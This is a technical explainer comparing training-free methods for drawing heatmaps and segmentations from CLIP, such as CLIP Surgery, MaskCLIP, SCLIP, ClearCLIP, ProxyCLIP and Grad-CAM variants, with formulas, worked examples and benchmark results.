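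Zhao and colleagues tested whether the regions CLIP Surgery highlights affect CLIP's output. On ImageNet, its maps for the correct class had an IMD of 0.070, so the highlighted regions did matter to some extent. With whole captions from COCO, the IMD was negative, at −0.037 for matching a caption to the right image and −0.061 for matching an image to the right caption. Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak deletion results on ImageNet to nearly uniform heat across the object, which gives little indication of which pixels to remove first.

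### Subtracting what the texts have in common

Feature surgery works on the comparison between patches and texts. It needs a list of N candidate texts, such as all the class names in a dataset. Let x be the vector of one patch and t_k the vector of text k, both scaled to length 1. The first step multiplies them channel by channel, without adding up the results:

m_(k,c) = x_c · t_(k,c)

The second step gives each text a weight based on how well it matches the whole image. A softmax over the image's scores with the N texts, multiplied by τ = 2, gives a probability p_k for each text. Dividing by the mean probability gives weights that average 1:

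w_k = p_k / mean(p)

The third step calculates the shared part of each channel, and the fourth subtracts it and adds up the channels:

r_c = (1/N) Σ_k w_k m_(k,c)

S_k = Σ_c (m_(k,c) − r_c)

S_k is the patch's heat for text k before the usual rescaling. Li and colleagues use the weights because texts that clearly match the image contribute more of the unwanted heat.

Suppose the text features have two channels, with "dog" at (0.6, 0.8) and "grass" at (−0.6, 0.8), so the texts differ only in the first channel. A patch on the dog is (1, 0), and a patch on an irrelevant spot on a wall is (0, 1). If the whole image scores 0.85 with "dog" and 0.75 with "grass", the softmax gives 0.55 and 0.45, and the weights are 1.1 and 0.9.

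| Patch | Products for "dog" | Products for "grass" | Shared part | Heat for "dog" before | Heat for "dog" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0.6, 0) | (−0.6, 0) | (0.06, 0) | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Wall | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0 |

Before the subtraction, the wall has higher saliency than the dog. The subtraction removes the wall's saliency because the wall matched both texts equally well, while the dog keeps most of its own.

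The separate channels turn out not to matter for the final map. Adding them up turns the formula into

S_k = x · (t_k − t̄), where t̄ = (1/N) Σ_j w_j t_j

Feature surgery is therefore the same as subtracting a weighted average of all the text vectors from the text vector before comparing it with the patches.

On PASCAL Context, adding feature surgery to architecture surgery raises the mSC from 31.15% to 34.32% and the mIoU from 43.47% to 46.28%. The journal version also tests feature surgery alone, which the preprint did not, and reports an mSC of −18.20%, slightly worse than raw CLIP's −16.73%. Heat shared between texts is therefore not the main cause of the inversion, at least when that heat is estimated by averaging over the class names.

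### Why the top class stays the same

At any one patch, the operation subtracts the same amount from every text's score. On the dog patch in the example, "dog" goes from 0.6 to 0.54 and "grass" from −0.6 to −0.66, so the gap is still 1.2. Similarly, if the class token is used instead of a patch, the class that ranked first for the whole image still ranks first. The operation can change a heatmap because the amount subtracted differs from patch to patch.

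Li and colleagues therefore say that feature surgery is unsuitable for ordinary classification and segmentation, which both pick the text with the highest score. But in their ablation, they report that adding feature surgery to architecture surgery raises segmentation mIoU from 27.52% to 29.3%, a gain the formula can't produce.

A difference between the formula and the released code may explain it. The formula subtracts the shared part from the unweighted products, whereas xmed-lab's code multiplies the products by the weights before subtracting. The weighting can change how texts rank at a patch. For example, if two texts have cosines of 0.21 and 0.20 with a patch and weights of 0.9 and 1.1, the weighted values are 0.189 and 0.220, so the second text ranks higher.

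### Dependence on the other texts

The subtraction also makes the map for "dog" depend on which other texts are in the list. Suppose we replace "grass" in the example with "puppy", and CLIP gives "puppy" exactly the same vector as "dog". The shared part then equals the products, and the heat for "dog" is zero everywhere. Real synonyms have slightly different vectors, so small differences would remain, and the rescaling would stretch them to the full range from 0 to 1.

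CLIP's score for the image and "dog" does not change when someone adds "puppy" to the list of class names, so a map that does change can't be an explanation of that score alone. It is easier to defend as an explanation of a choice among the class names, since it shows where the image matches "dog" better than it matches the average class name. A patch that is equally similar to every class name doesn't affect the choice, and its value in the map is zero.

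With only one text, the method needs a substitute for the list. The single weight is then 1, the shared part equals the products, and every patch gets a heat of zero. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the products for the empty text that they had used to study the hot spots:

S = x · (t − t_empty)

The map no longer depends on a list of classes, but it still depends on the choice of reference. The released code uses a slightly different reference. It inserts an empty string into the 85 templates it uses for class names, averages the results, and subtracts that average. Because the templates produce phrases such as "a photo of a .", the subtraction also removes whatever the words "a photo of" contribute.

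### Gains over raw CLIP

With both operations, the mSC is positive for all five CLIP models on all four datasets:

| Image encoder | ImageNet-S50 | VOC 2012 | PASCAL Context | COCO 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43.28 | 44.60 | 32.44 | 33.80 |
| ResNet-101 | 43.22 | 44.07 | 32.21 | 35.50 |
| ViT-B/32 | 36.72 | 41.15 | 32.90 | 31.35 |
| ViT-B/16 | 36.50 | 41.64 | 34.32 | 35.43 |
| ViT-L/14 | 28.25 | 34.89 | 28.11 | 32.54 |
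| Average gain over raw CLIP | 59.36 | 65.21 | 47.72 | 55.40 |

The average gain in mIoU ranges from 22.11 points on COCO 2017 to 35.95 on VOC 2012. For ViT-B/16 on VOC 2012, mIoU rises from 17.36% to 55.78%. The largest model, ViT-L/14, has the lowest mSC on three of the four datasets. The ResNets do at least as well as the transformers on ImageNet-S50 and VOC 2012, although CLIP Surgery changes only one attention step in them.

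CLIP Surgery needs one pass through the image encoder and no gradients, and Li and colleagues present it as efficient. But Zhao and colleagues measured 2.94 seconds per image, compared with 0.0165 seconds for their own gradient-based method. Encoding the texts may account for much of this time. A list of 59 classes in 85 templates makes 5,015 sentences, though a user who saves the resulting vectors only has to encode the sentences once.

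### Prompting Segment Anything and other uses

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, outlines an object when a user marks it with points. It performs poorly when the only prompt is text. Li and colleagues use CLIP Surgery to convert a text into points:

1. Draw the map for the text and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
2. Mark the locations with heat above 0.8 as part of the object.
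3. Mark an equal number of the coldest locations as background.
4. Give both sets of points to SAM, which draws the mask.

An inverted map is especially harmful here because the points taken from it label the background as the object and the object as the background for SAM. On PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16, points from the raw map gave an mIoU of 5.11%. Architecture surgery raised this to 38.76%, and both operations together raised it to 40.71%. This is still below the 46.28% for the map itself, although the two figures may not be strictly comparable, since a map's IoU depends on the cut-off. According to a comment in the released demo, SAM's mask sometimes needs improvement even when the points are accurate.

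Feature surgery also helps with multi-label recognition, where an image can have several correct labels and no heatmap is needed. It uses the class token instead of the patches. The usual measure, mean average precision (mAP), depends on whether images with a label score higher for it than images without it. An image that resembles every text can rank too high for labels it lacks, and the subtraction corrects this. On NUS-Wide, a dataset of web photographs, mAP rose from 35.58% to 47.19% with ViT-B/16.

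Li and colleagues also drew maps for whole captions and showed which caption tokens best matched the image. The closing marker was most often the best match, and words such as "in" and "of" also scored highly. Many objects in the images stayed dark. Li and colleagues explain this by saying that training uses only the text token most similar to the image. This is mistaken, because CLIP always takes the text vector from the closing marker, whatever its similarity.

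*PromptAD* (2024) uses the value-value path to detect anomalies and trains only on normal images. Li and colleagues also suggest using CLIP Surgery for anomaly detection, but they warn that tiny defects would need additional techniques to restore detail. At the standard image size, CLIP Surgery's maps have between 7 × 7 and 16 × 16 cells.

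## Other training-free changes to CLIP's attention

CLIP Surgery belongs to a family of methods that improve CLIP's patch vectors without training. Most of the others target open-vocabulary segmentation, where the user supplies any list of class names. All of them keep CLIP's weights and compare each patch with the text as usual, but they change which patches exchange information, mostly in the last layer. Several also remove other parts of that layer.

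### Keeping each patch's own value

Zhou and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind, MaskCLIP, in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*. They had first tried fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder for segmentation. The fine-tuned model worked for classes labeled in the training data but failed for others, so they looked for a method that left the weights unchanged.

Their argument starts from the attention-pooling layer of the ResNet version. This layer takes a weighted sum of the values vᵢ and applies a linear map F, which can just as well go inside the sum:

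F(Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ) = Σᵢ aᵢ F(vᵢ)

The image vector is therefore a weighted average of the vectors F(vᵢ), one for each location. MaskCLIP drops the queries and keys and compares each F(vᵢ) directly with a text. The equivalent change in a vision transformer is to have each patch in the last layer take in only its own value. Zhou and colleagues keep the residual connection in that layer, while *Grounding Everything* describes MaskCLIP as also dropping the last feed-forward step.

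With ViT-B/16, this raised the mIoU on PASCAL Context from 9.0% to 21.7%. Two refinements, prompt denoising and key smoothing, brought it to 25.5%. Prompt denoising removes class names that score below 0.5 everywhere in the image. Key smoothing combines the predictions of patches that have similar keys. This makes the result less noisy but can smooth too much. In one photograph, it labelled every pixel "horse".

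### How the weights move a patch's content

In a hypothetical image with four patches, two are on a dog and two on grass. Each patch's value has two numbers, one for dog content and one for grass content. The dog patches have the value (2, 0) and the grass patches (0, 2). Comparing queries with keys gives the first dog patch the weights in the top row below. In value-value attention, the dot product of this patch's value with each dog patch's value is 4, and with each grass patch's value it is 0. Multiplying by a scale factor of 1/2 gives 2 and 0, and the softmax then gives each dog patch a weight of 0.44 and each grass patch 0.06.

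| Attention of the first dog patch | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Grass 1 | Grass 2 | Output (dog, grass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | (0.40, 1.60) |
| Value-value | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 | (1.76, 0.24) |
| Own value only (MaskCLIP) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |

With the query-key weights, the token at the dog's position has four times as much grass content as dog content. If the grass patches attend to the dog just as unevenly, their output is (1.60, 0.40), and the map for "dog" is inverted.

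Wang, Mei and Yuille (2023) show a real case like this in *SCLIP*. They gave CLIP a photograph of a flamingo, water and land, and ten class names. CLIP picked the right classes but labelled the flamingo as water, and the water and land as flamingo. Patches in very different parts of the image also had similar attention maps in the last layer, so Wang and colleagues attribute the mislabelling to the attention step.

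### Comparing queries with queries and keys with keys

SCLIP replaces the last layer's attention weights with the sum of two sets of weights, one from comparing queries with queries and the other from comparing keys with keys:

softmax(s · QQᵀ) + softmax(s · KKᵀ)

The method leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. It averaged 38.2% mIoU over eight segmentation benchmarks, compared with 30.3% for MaskCLIP and 14.1% for unmodified CLIP.

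The learned matrices contribute little to this. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with a single random matrix, mIoU on VOC fell only from 59.1% to 57.1%. Comparing the tokens directly, with no matrix, gave 57.5%. As with CLIP Surgery, applying the same transformation to both sides of the comparison is what matters.

Wang and colleagues also tried sharpening the ordinary attention, so that each patch attends mostly to the few patches that best match its query. In the extreme case, where each patch attends only to its top match, the mIoU on VOC fell from 18.8% to 14.8%. So besides being too diffuse, the ordinary attention often seems to give the most weight to the wrong patches. Restricting attention to a window of 3 × 3 patches worked much better, with an mIoU of 42.9%.

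GEM (Grounding Everything Module), the method in *Grounding Everything*, builds on CLIP Surgery's second path. It scales the queries to length 1, so that a long vector can't attract attention merely through its length. It then replaces each query with a weighted average of all the queries, in which similar ones count most, and scales the results to length 1 again. The similarities between these averaged vectors determine how the patches mix their values. GEM does the same with keys and with values, then adds up the three outputs and divides by 2. (*VideoGEM* (2025), which extends the method to video, describes this step as an average.)

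The averaging pulls similar vectors closer together, so repeating it forms clusters. In a simulation with 20 random vectors, more repetitions produced fewer and larger clusters. Two repetitions worked best on VOC, where an image contains 1.5 classes on average, and one worked best on PASCAL Context, where the average is 4.8. The paper says it uses one repetition throughout, but its main result on VOC, 46.2%, matches the ablation's figure for two.

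### Removing the residual connection

The last layer adds its attention output to what each token already contained (the residual). *ClearCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested segmentation using each part separately on COCO-Stuff, a dataset that labels both objects and surroundings. The attention output alone gave an mIoU of 11.6%, compared with 4.4% for the sum and 0.01% for the residual alone.

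They trace the problem to a few channels with very large values, which most patches share. In the last layer, the largest values are nearly 90 times as high as in early layers, whereas in DINO they remain stable. A large shared component raises the cosine similarity between all patches. In the example above, value-value attention gives the dog patches (1.76, 0.24) and the grass patches (0.24, 1.76), so their cosines with a "dog" text at (1, 0) are 0.99 and 0.14. Adding a residual of (6, 6) to both changes these to 0.78 and 0.63. The dog patches still score higher, but small disturbances can now change the order.

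ClearCLIP uses query-query attention in the last layer and removes both the residual connection and the feed-forward step. Removing the residual matters most in ViT-L/14, where the residual is much larger. Query-query attention alone did worse than CLIP's ordinary attention in this model. On five datasets, ClearCLIP reached 34.5% with ViT-L/14, while SCLIP reached 23.6%. Lan and colleagues also note that SCLIP adds two sets of weights, which roughly doubles the attention output relative to the residual. Some of SCLIP's gain may come from this doubling.

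NACLIP (Neighbour-Aware CLIP), which Hajimiri, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2024), in *Pay Attention to Your Neighbours*, introduced, removes the same two parts. It compares keys with keys and adds a bonus ω for nearby patches:

softmax(s · KKᵀ + ω), where ω = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

With σ = 5 patches, the bonus is 1 for the patch itself, 0.61 at a distance of five patches and 0.14 at ten. The bonus is added before the softmax, so it multiplies a patch's weight by at most about 2.7 relative to a patch with no bonus. A distant patch can still receive more weight than a nearby one if its key is similar enough.

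Both papers tested the attention and the removals separately, and they found almost the same pattern (average mIoU in %):

| Last layer of ViT-B/16 | ClearCLIP, five datasets | NACLIP, eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 12.6 | 13.6 |
| New attention only | 27.3 | 27.9 |
| Removals only | 27.6 | 29.7 |
| Both | 37.5 | 39.4 |

Removing the residual connection and feed-forward step improves CLIP's segmentation as much as changing the last layer's attention does, even with ordinary attention. Bad attention in the last layer is therefore not the only reason CLIP segments poorly.

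On VOC, the new attention helps when the evaluation includes the background. When Hajimiri and colleagues left the background out, the removals alone scored 81.4%, slightly more than the 79.7% for complete NACLIP. When they included it, the removals alone scored only 37.5%, against 58.9% for complete NACLIP. This is probably because ordinary attention spreads the object's content over the whole image, which does no harm if the evaluation ignores the background but is a serious error if the background should be labelled as such.

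### Borrowing similarities from another model

In *ProxyCLIP*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how well the similarity of two patches predicts whether they belong to the same class. Comparing queries with queries, keys with keys, or values with values predicted this better than CLIP's ordinary attention. Comparing patch vectors from DINO or the Segment Anything Model worked better still.

ProxyCLIP therefore takes the values from CLIP and the weights from DINO. Let X contain DINO's patch vectors, scaled to length 1, and let m be the mean of all their pairwise cosines. The method computes

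A = γ (XXᵀ − βm), with β = 1.2 and γ = 3

It gives zero weight to every pair with a negative A and applies a softmax to the rest. If m is 0.25, the cut-off is a cosine of 0.3. A patch with a cosine of 0.6 then enters the softmax with a value of 3 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.9, while one with a cosine of 0.2 has no influence.

Without the cut-off and the rescaling, the average mIoU over eight datasets falls from 42.3% to 25.0%. DINO's own attention weights give only 24.1%, so the benefit comes from the similarity of its patch vectors. Features from the Segment Anything Model, DINOv2 or the image generator Stable Diffusion give between 40.8% and 41.8%, so the method doesn't depend on DINO.

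The methods differ as follows:

| Method | Weights applied to CLIP's values | Parts removed | Outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | softmax(s · QKᵀ) | None | None |
| MaskCLIP | 1 for the patch itself, 0 for others | Queries and keys; in some accounts the feed-forward step | None |
| SCLIP | softmax(s · QQᵀ) + softmax(s · KKᵀ) | None | None |
| GEM | Repeated comparison of Q, K and V, each with itself | Feed-forward steps on the second path | None |
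| NACLIP | softmax(s · KKᵀ + ω) | Residual connection, feed-forward step | None |
| ClearCLIP | softmax(s · QQᵀ) | Residual connection, feed-forward step | None |
| ProxyCLIP | softmax(A), without negative entries | Residual connection, feed-forward step | DINO or similar |

### Outlier tokens and registers

In many vision transformers, a few patch tokens have abnormally large norms (vector lengths). In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found these tokens in DINOv2 and in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. In DINOv2, they make up about 2% of the tokens and have roughly ten times the usual norm. They mostly occur in uniform background areas.

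To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on individual tokens. The classifiers correctly identified a token's position in the image 41.7% of the time for normal tokens and 22.8% for outliers. Outliers were much better for recognizing the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, classifiers reached 79.1% accuracy with one outlier token and 17.1% with one normal token. The researchers infer that the model discards the local content of redundant patches and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

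They fix this by training the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't belong to any patch. The model then stores the information in the registers, and the outliers disappear. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed about the same (59.9% without registers, 60.1% with them), but adding registers requires retraining the model.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, achieve the same effect in a finished model. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the outliers appear after the feed-forward step of layer 6, and fewer than ten of its neurons (single hidden units) seem to drive them. The method works as follows:

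1. Run the model on a set of images and find the tokens with very large norms.
2. Select the neurons in the preceding layers that are most active at those tokens.
3. Add an extra token, initially all zeros, to the input.
4. Whenever the model runs, copy each selected neuron's highest activation to the extra token and set its activation to zero everywhere else.

The large norms then move to the extra token, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stays at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off instead lowers accuracy by about 20%, so accuracy depends on what the outliers store.

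Outliers partly explain why background patches carry information about the whole image. They could also plausibly cause the isolated hot spots that appear in maps for any text. But they are probably too few to cause the inversion directly. At 2% of patches, ViT-B/16 would have about four outliers among its 196 patches. If the background covers 147 patches, raising four of them from no heat to full heat adds only 2.7 percentage points to the background's average. By comparison, the mSC of this model's raw maps is between −17% and −23%.

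The outliers could have a larger effect through attention. Hajimiri and colleagues note that, even under SCLIP, patches can give more attention weight to a patch with a very long key vector than to themselves. That patch's content would then spread to the others. However, Jiang and colleagues found that moving the outliers barely changed how well a trained linear classifier could segment ADE20K from OpenCLIP's patch tokens (40.2% before, 40.3% after). Most patches therefore seem to keep their local content despite the outliers.

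Studies also define outliers differently. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines them as the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model, so every model has outliers, even if their norms are only slightly above the rest.

### Segmentation scores under one protocol

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. The SCLIP paper reports 59.1% on VOC, but the ClearCLIP paper reports 51.4% for SCLIP when run with the standard class names and larger input images. For MaskCLIP on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, published figures range from 12.6% to 24.9%.

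In the ProxyCLIP paper, Lan and colleagues ran four methods themselves on two large models, with the same image sizes and text templates and no clean-up of the results. The figures are mIoU in %:

| Method | VOC with background, ViT-L/14 | ADE20K, ViT-L/14 | Eight datasets, ViT-L/14 | Eight datasets, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 8.2 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| MaskCLIP | 23.3 | 7.2 | 13.9 | 19.3 |
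| SCLIP | 43.5 | 10.9 | 29.0 | 29.1 |
| ProxyCLIP | 60.6 | 22.6 | 43.0 | 44.4 |

MaskCLIP and SCLIP average 27.9% and 38.2% with ViT-B/16, and both do worse with the larger ViT-L/14. ProxyCLIP does slightly better with the larger model. Some of ProxyCLIP's advantage comes from finer resolution, since the DINO model it uses has patches of 8 × 8 pixels.

Work in 2026 continues both to change CLIP's own attention and to add outside models, according to *OV-Stitcher* (2026). Much of it deals with large images, which these methods usually process in overlapping windows. A patch can't attend to parts of its object outside its window. *Looking Beyond the Window* (2026) lets attention extend across windows and adjusts its strength to the size of the object. *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation in Remote Sensing via Hierarchical Attention Masking* (2026) steers attention towards related patches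 in aerial and satellite images.

### What good segmentation shows about the score

Segmentation can succeed even when the heatmap for a single name is inverted, so an evaluation in *Grounding Everything* is a better test of heatmaps. It draws a map for each class present in an image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and treats everything above 0.5 as the object. It then checks the result against points that people have marked as on or off the object, using images from OpenImages V7, which has 5,827 classes. Unmodified CLIP scored 27.6%, MaskCLIP 42.0%, CLIP Surgery 47.8% and GEM 50.9%, so the changes improve maps for single texts too.

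As explanations of the score, these maps share CLIP Surgery's limitation. A hot patch shows what content was available to the class token, not how much of it reached the class token. The new attention weights aren't used to compute the score, and some have little to do with CLIP. In one test, Hajimiri and colleagues used only the bonus for nearby patches, which gives the same attention weights for every image. This raised the average mIoU from 13.6% to 25.9%, even though such weights can't reveal what CLIP attended to in a particular photograph.

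ProxyCLIP could improve the segmentation but explain CLIP's similarity score less accurately. DINO's similarities group patches that look like parts of one object, so they could spread the heat over a dog's whole body even if CLIP recognized the dog by its head alone.

MaskCLIP is more closely connected to the score, especially in the ResNet version, where the image vector is exactly the weighted sum of the vectors that the map uses. But the map leaves out the weights. Suppose a location on the dog has a dot product of 0.30 with the text and a weight of 0.01, while one on the lawn has a dot product of 0.10 and a weight of 0.05. The dog location's value in the map is three times as high, but it contributes less to the sum (0.003, compared with 0.005 for the lawn location).

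## Grad-CAM applied to the image-text score

Grad-CAM measures how the image-text score would change if the values in a chosen layer changed, and uses this to weight each channel in the heatmap. It does not alter CLIP's attention, as some other methods do, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

### From gradients to channel weights

In a classifier, Grad-CAM starts from the score of one class. In CLIP, the image-text score S takes its place. Let Aₖ(i) be the value of channel k at location i, and N the number of locations. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all locations to get one weight, then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero:

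wₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i)

M(i) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i))

The channels are the same for every text, and only their weights change. *GreenRFM* (2026), a radiology model, applies this formula to CT and MRI volumes with prompts that describe a pathology. *Active Prompt Learning with Vision-Language Model Priors* (2024) generalizes the formula by replacing the class with any target feature vector that can be compared with the image vector.

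Chen, Li and colleagues point out in *gScoreCAM* that CLIP's ResNets lack the pooling and classification layers that the original class activation map (CAM) takes its weights from. Gradients are a natural substitute because, in the networks CAM was designed for, they equal those weights up to a constant factor.

### Choosing a layer

For the ResNets, Chen and colleagues use the output of the last convolutional block, just before the attention pooling. In RN50x16, a larger ResNet version of CLIP, this output is a 12 × 12 grid with 3,072 channels.

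In a transformer, a map from the last layer would be blank, because the gradients for the final patch tokens are zero. Chen and colleagues therefore use the second-last layer. In ViT-B/32, they take its 50 output tokens, drop the class token and arrange the other 49 in a 7 × 7 grid with 768 channels. Zhao and colleagues make the same choice.

Grad-CAM can be set up in many other ways. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six places in each layer to take the channels from and two ways to compute the weights, either by averaging the patches' gradients or by using the class token's gradient. This gives 144 versions for a 12-layer model. They drew maps from many of these versions for one photograph of a terrier, using an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 rather than CLIP. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted the surroundings, and some looked almost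 inverted. Maps from intermediate layers often looked more plausible than those from the last layer.

This freedom makes it easy to pick the map that looks best, and most papers give readers little help in checking the choice. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers, including CLIP. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and just 26 either justified their version or explicitly followed earlier work on transformers.

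*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes taking activations and gradients from the final feed-forward network of CLIP's image encoder, where the patch gradients should be zero. Producing a non-blank map would require the class token's gradient or an earlier layer. The paper also gives the target as a prompt's probability in one place and its similarity score in another, which can produce quite different maps.

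### Why the background can still win

Grad-CAM also highlights the background more than the object, though less severely than the raw patch-text maps do. Li and colleagues tested it on three datasets and found an average mSC of −12.26% for ViT-B/16 and −9.75% for ViT-B/32, compared with −19.13% and −23.46% for the raw maps.

Negative weights are a further problem. Chen and colleagues examined Grad-CAM on 4,000 random samples and found that about 47% of the weights were negative and that the average map, before clipping, was negative everywhere. The channels pass through a ReLU first and have no negative values, so the negative values in the map must come from the weights. Since fewer than half of the weights are negative, the negative ones must be larger in magnitude or fall on more active channels.

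A small example shows what this does to a map:

| | Weight | Value on dog | Value on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | +0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Channel B | −0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 0 | −0.6 |

Clipping turns both sums into 0, so the map is blank. If we change one line of code to rescale the sums to run from 0 to 1 instead, the dog gets 1 and the grass gets 0. The map then looks perfect, even though the dog's sum was zero and the dog is highlighted only because the grass's sum was negative.

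Some of the negative heat comes from the cosine itself. Let u be the image vector, û the same vector scaled to length 1, and t the text vector, also of length 1. The gradient of the score with respect to u is

g = (t − S û) / |u|

The dot product of g and u is (S|u| − S|u|) / |u| = 0, because lengthening the image vector doesn't change its angle to the text. If CLIP averaged its locations and projected the result, the heat before clipping would therefore sum to zero over the whole image, whatever the score, and any map that wasn't flat would be negative somewhere. With CLIP's attention pooling and position vectors, the sum need not be zero and can be negative.

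Chen and colleagues also checked whether Grad-CAM's weights favour useful channels. They treated each channel as a heatmap, measured its overlap with the object at many cut-offs, and averaged the results using Grad-CAM's weights, leaving out the negative ones. The average was 0.0390, barely above the 0.0380 they got by weighting all channels equally. This test measures localization, so a high weight for "racket" could still be right for a channel that responds to a tennis court, if CLIP relies on the court.

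In a transformer, averaging the gradients also loses information about location. In one attention head of the last layer, the class token receives Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is its attention to patch i and vᵢ is that patch's value. If h is the gradient of the score with respect to this sum, then the gradient with respect to vᵢ is aᵢh, ignoring the patches' further influence through their keys. Patches with more attention have larger gradients, but Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all patches to get one set of weights. If we apply it to the values, the heat of patch i is therefore proportional to h · vᵢ, without the factor aᵢ.

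MaskCLIP's maps leave out the same factor, which may be why Zhao and colleagues found that both Grad-CAM and MaskCLIP highlight points unrelated to the text. They conclude that transformer layer outputs are unsuitable for CAM methods. Their own method, Grad-ECLIP, gives each location a weight as well.

### Letting the texts compete

Grad-CAM can also start from the probability that CLIP assigns to one text in a list. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) do this in *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter*. Their method, CLIP-ES, makes masks for training a segmentation model. Its input includes labels for the objects in each image, but not their locations.

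Lin and colleagues found that ordinary Grad-CAM maps confuse objects with their usual surroundings, such as a boat with water. They suspect that CLIP's training is responsible. A caption can mention a boat and water together, so the two concepts don't have to compete with each other. CLIP-ES makes them compete through a softmax over the texts:

p_c = exp(Y_c) / Σⱼ exp(Yⱼ)

*Foundation Model Assisted Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) states that Y_c is the cosine similarity between the image and text c, divided by a temperature τ. When τ = 0.01, a text whose cosine similarity is 0.02 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable.

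Raising Y_c increases p_c at the rate p_c(1 − p_c), while raising a rival's Yⱼ decreases it at the rate p_c pⱼ. For any one channel, let w_c be its ordinary Grad-CAM weight for text c, with Y_c as the target. By the chain rule, its new weight is

W_c = p_c(1 − p_c) w_c − Σ_(j≠c) p_c pⱼ wⱼ

Because 1 − p_c is the total probability of the rivals, this simplifies to

W_c = p_c Σ_(j≠c) pⱼ (w_c − wⱼ)

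A channel that supports all the texts equally gets a weight of zero. A channel that supports a competing text more than the target gets a negative weight, unless its weaker support for other competing texts offsets the difference.

In the following example, the only texts are "boat", with a probability of 0.6, and "water", with 0.4. The two channels respond to hulls and waves:

| | Hull channel | Wave channel |
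|---|---|---|
| Value on the boat | 2 | 1 |
| Value on the water | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary weight for "boat" | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary weight for "water" | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Softmax weight for "boat" | 0.072 | −0.024 |

The ordinary map for "boat" gives the boat 1.1 and the water 0.9, so it highlights them almost equally. With the softmax weights, the boat gets 0.12 and the water gets −0.072, which clipping turns into 0. The boat's lower value doesn't matter because the map is rescaled at the end.

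The result depends on which other names the target class is compared with. VOC has classes for boats and trains but not for water or railways, so Lin and colleagues add background names. The supplement to the conference version, *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter* (2023), lists 25 of them, including "grass", "sky", "water", "railroad" and "keyboard". For COCO they remove "keyboard" and "sign", which would clash with COCO's own classes.

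They tested each step on the VOC training images, before any refinement of the maps:

| Target of the gradient | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|
| Score before the softmax | 49.4 |
| Softmax over the 20 VOC classes | 53.3 |
| Softmax with background names | 58.6 |

The complete softmax improved "boat" by 22.8 points and "train" by 13.7, compared with 9.2 points over all classes. The largest reported gains are for objects whose typical surroundings are on the list, as expected from the formula.

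CLIP-ES gained even more accuracy by computing the score from the average of the final patch tokens instead of the class token. With the class token, mIoU was 14.8 points lower, at 43.8%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the class token concentrates on the patches that contribute most to it, while the average weights all patches equally and so covers objects more completely. But CLIP doesn't use this average for its score, so much of CLIP-ES's accuracy comes from explaining a different score from the one CLIP reports.

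The wording of the texts also affects the maps. If one object in an image gets most of the probability, it competes most strongly with the other objects and can suppress their maps. Lin and colleagues measured how evenly 20 templates spread probability over the objects present, and found that the more even templates generally gave better masks. They chose "a clean origami {}.", although it describes almost none of the photographs.

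They also put synonyms into one sentence so that the synonyms don't compete as separate texts. For the person class, they used "person with clothes, people, human" because the maps for "person" tended to highlight only faces. This raised the class's mIoU from 43.6% to 51.6%.

CLIP-ES then refines its maps by spreading heat between patches that attend to each other, within boxes drawn around the hot regions. This raises the mIoU to 70.8%, but heat can now reach a patch simply because it resembles a hot one.

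Other segmentation methods have adopted parts of this approach. *Frozen CLIP* (2024) reuses the background names and the origami template, and *CLIP as RNN* (2023) uses background texts to suppress regions that match none of the user's queries.

The softmax map gives a narrower explanation than the cosine map because it shows only which parts of the image favor "boat" over the other texts on the list. Water may well raise CLIP's score for "boat", and a faithful map of that score should then highlight it. But the softmax map leaves the water dark if the water raises the score for "water" even more. As with feature surgery, the map therefore depends on which other texts are on the list.

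### Finding a described object

An early use of Grad-CAM on CLIP was to pick which of several candidate boxes contains the object described by a phrase, such as "man with backpack". Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues (2022) used it as a baseline for their own method in *ReCLIP*.

For CLIP's ResNets they averaged the gradients as usual. For the transformers they used the class token's attention in the last layer, which has gradients even though the final patch tokens don't. They multiplied each attention weight by its own gradient, without averaging:

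G(i) = aᵢ × ∂S/∂aᵢ

In the notation above, ∂S/∂aᵢ is h · vᵢ, so G(i) equals aᵢ(h · vᵢ). Unlike ordinary Grad-CAM, this version keeps the attention weight.

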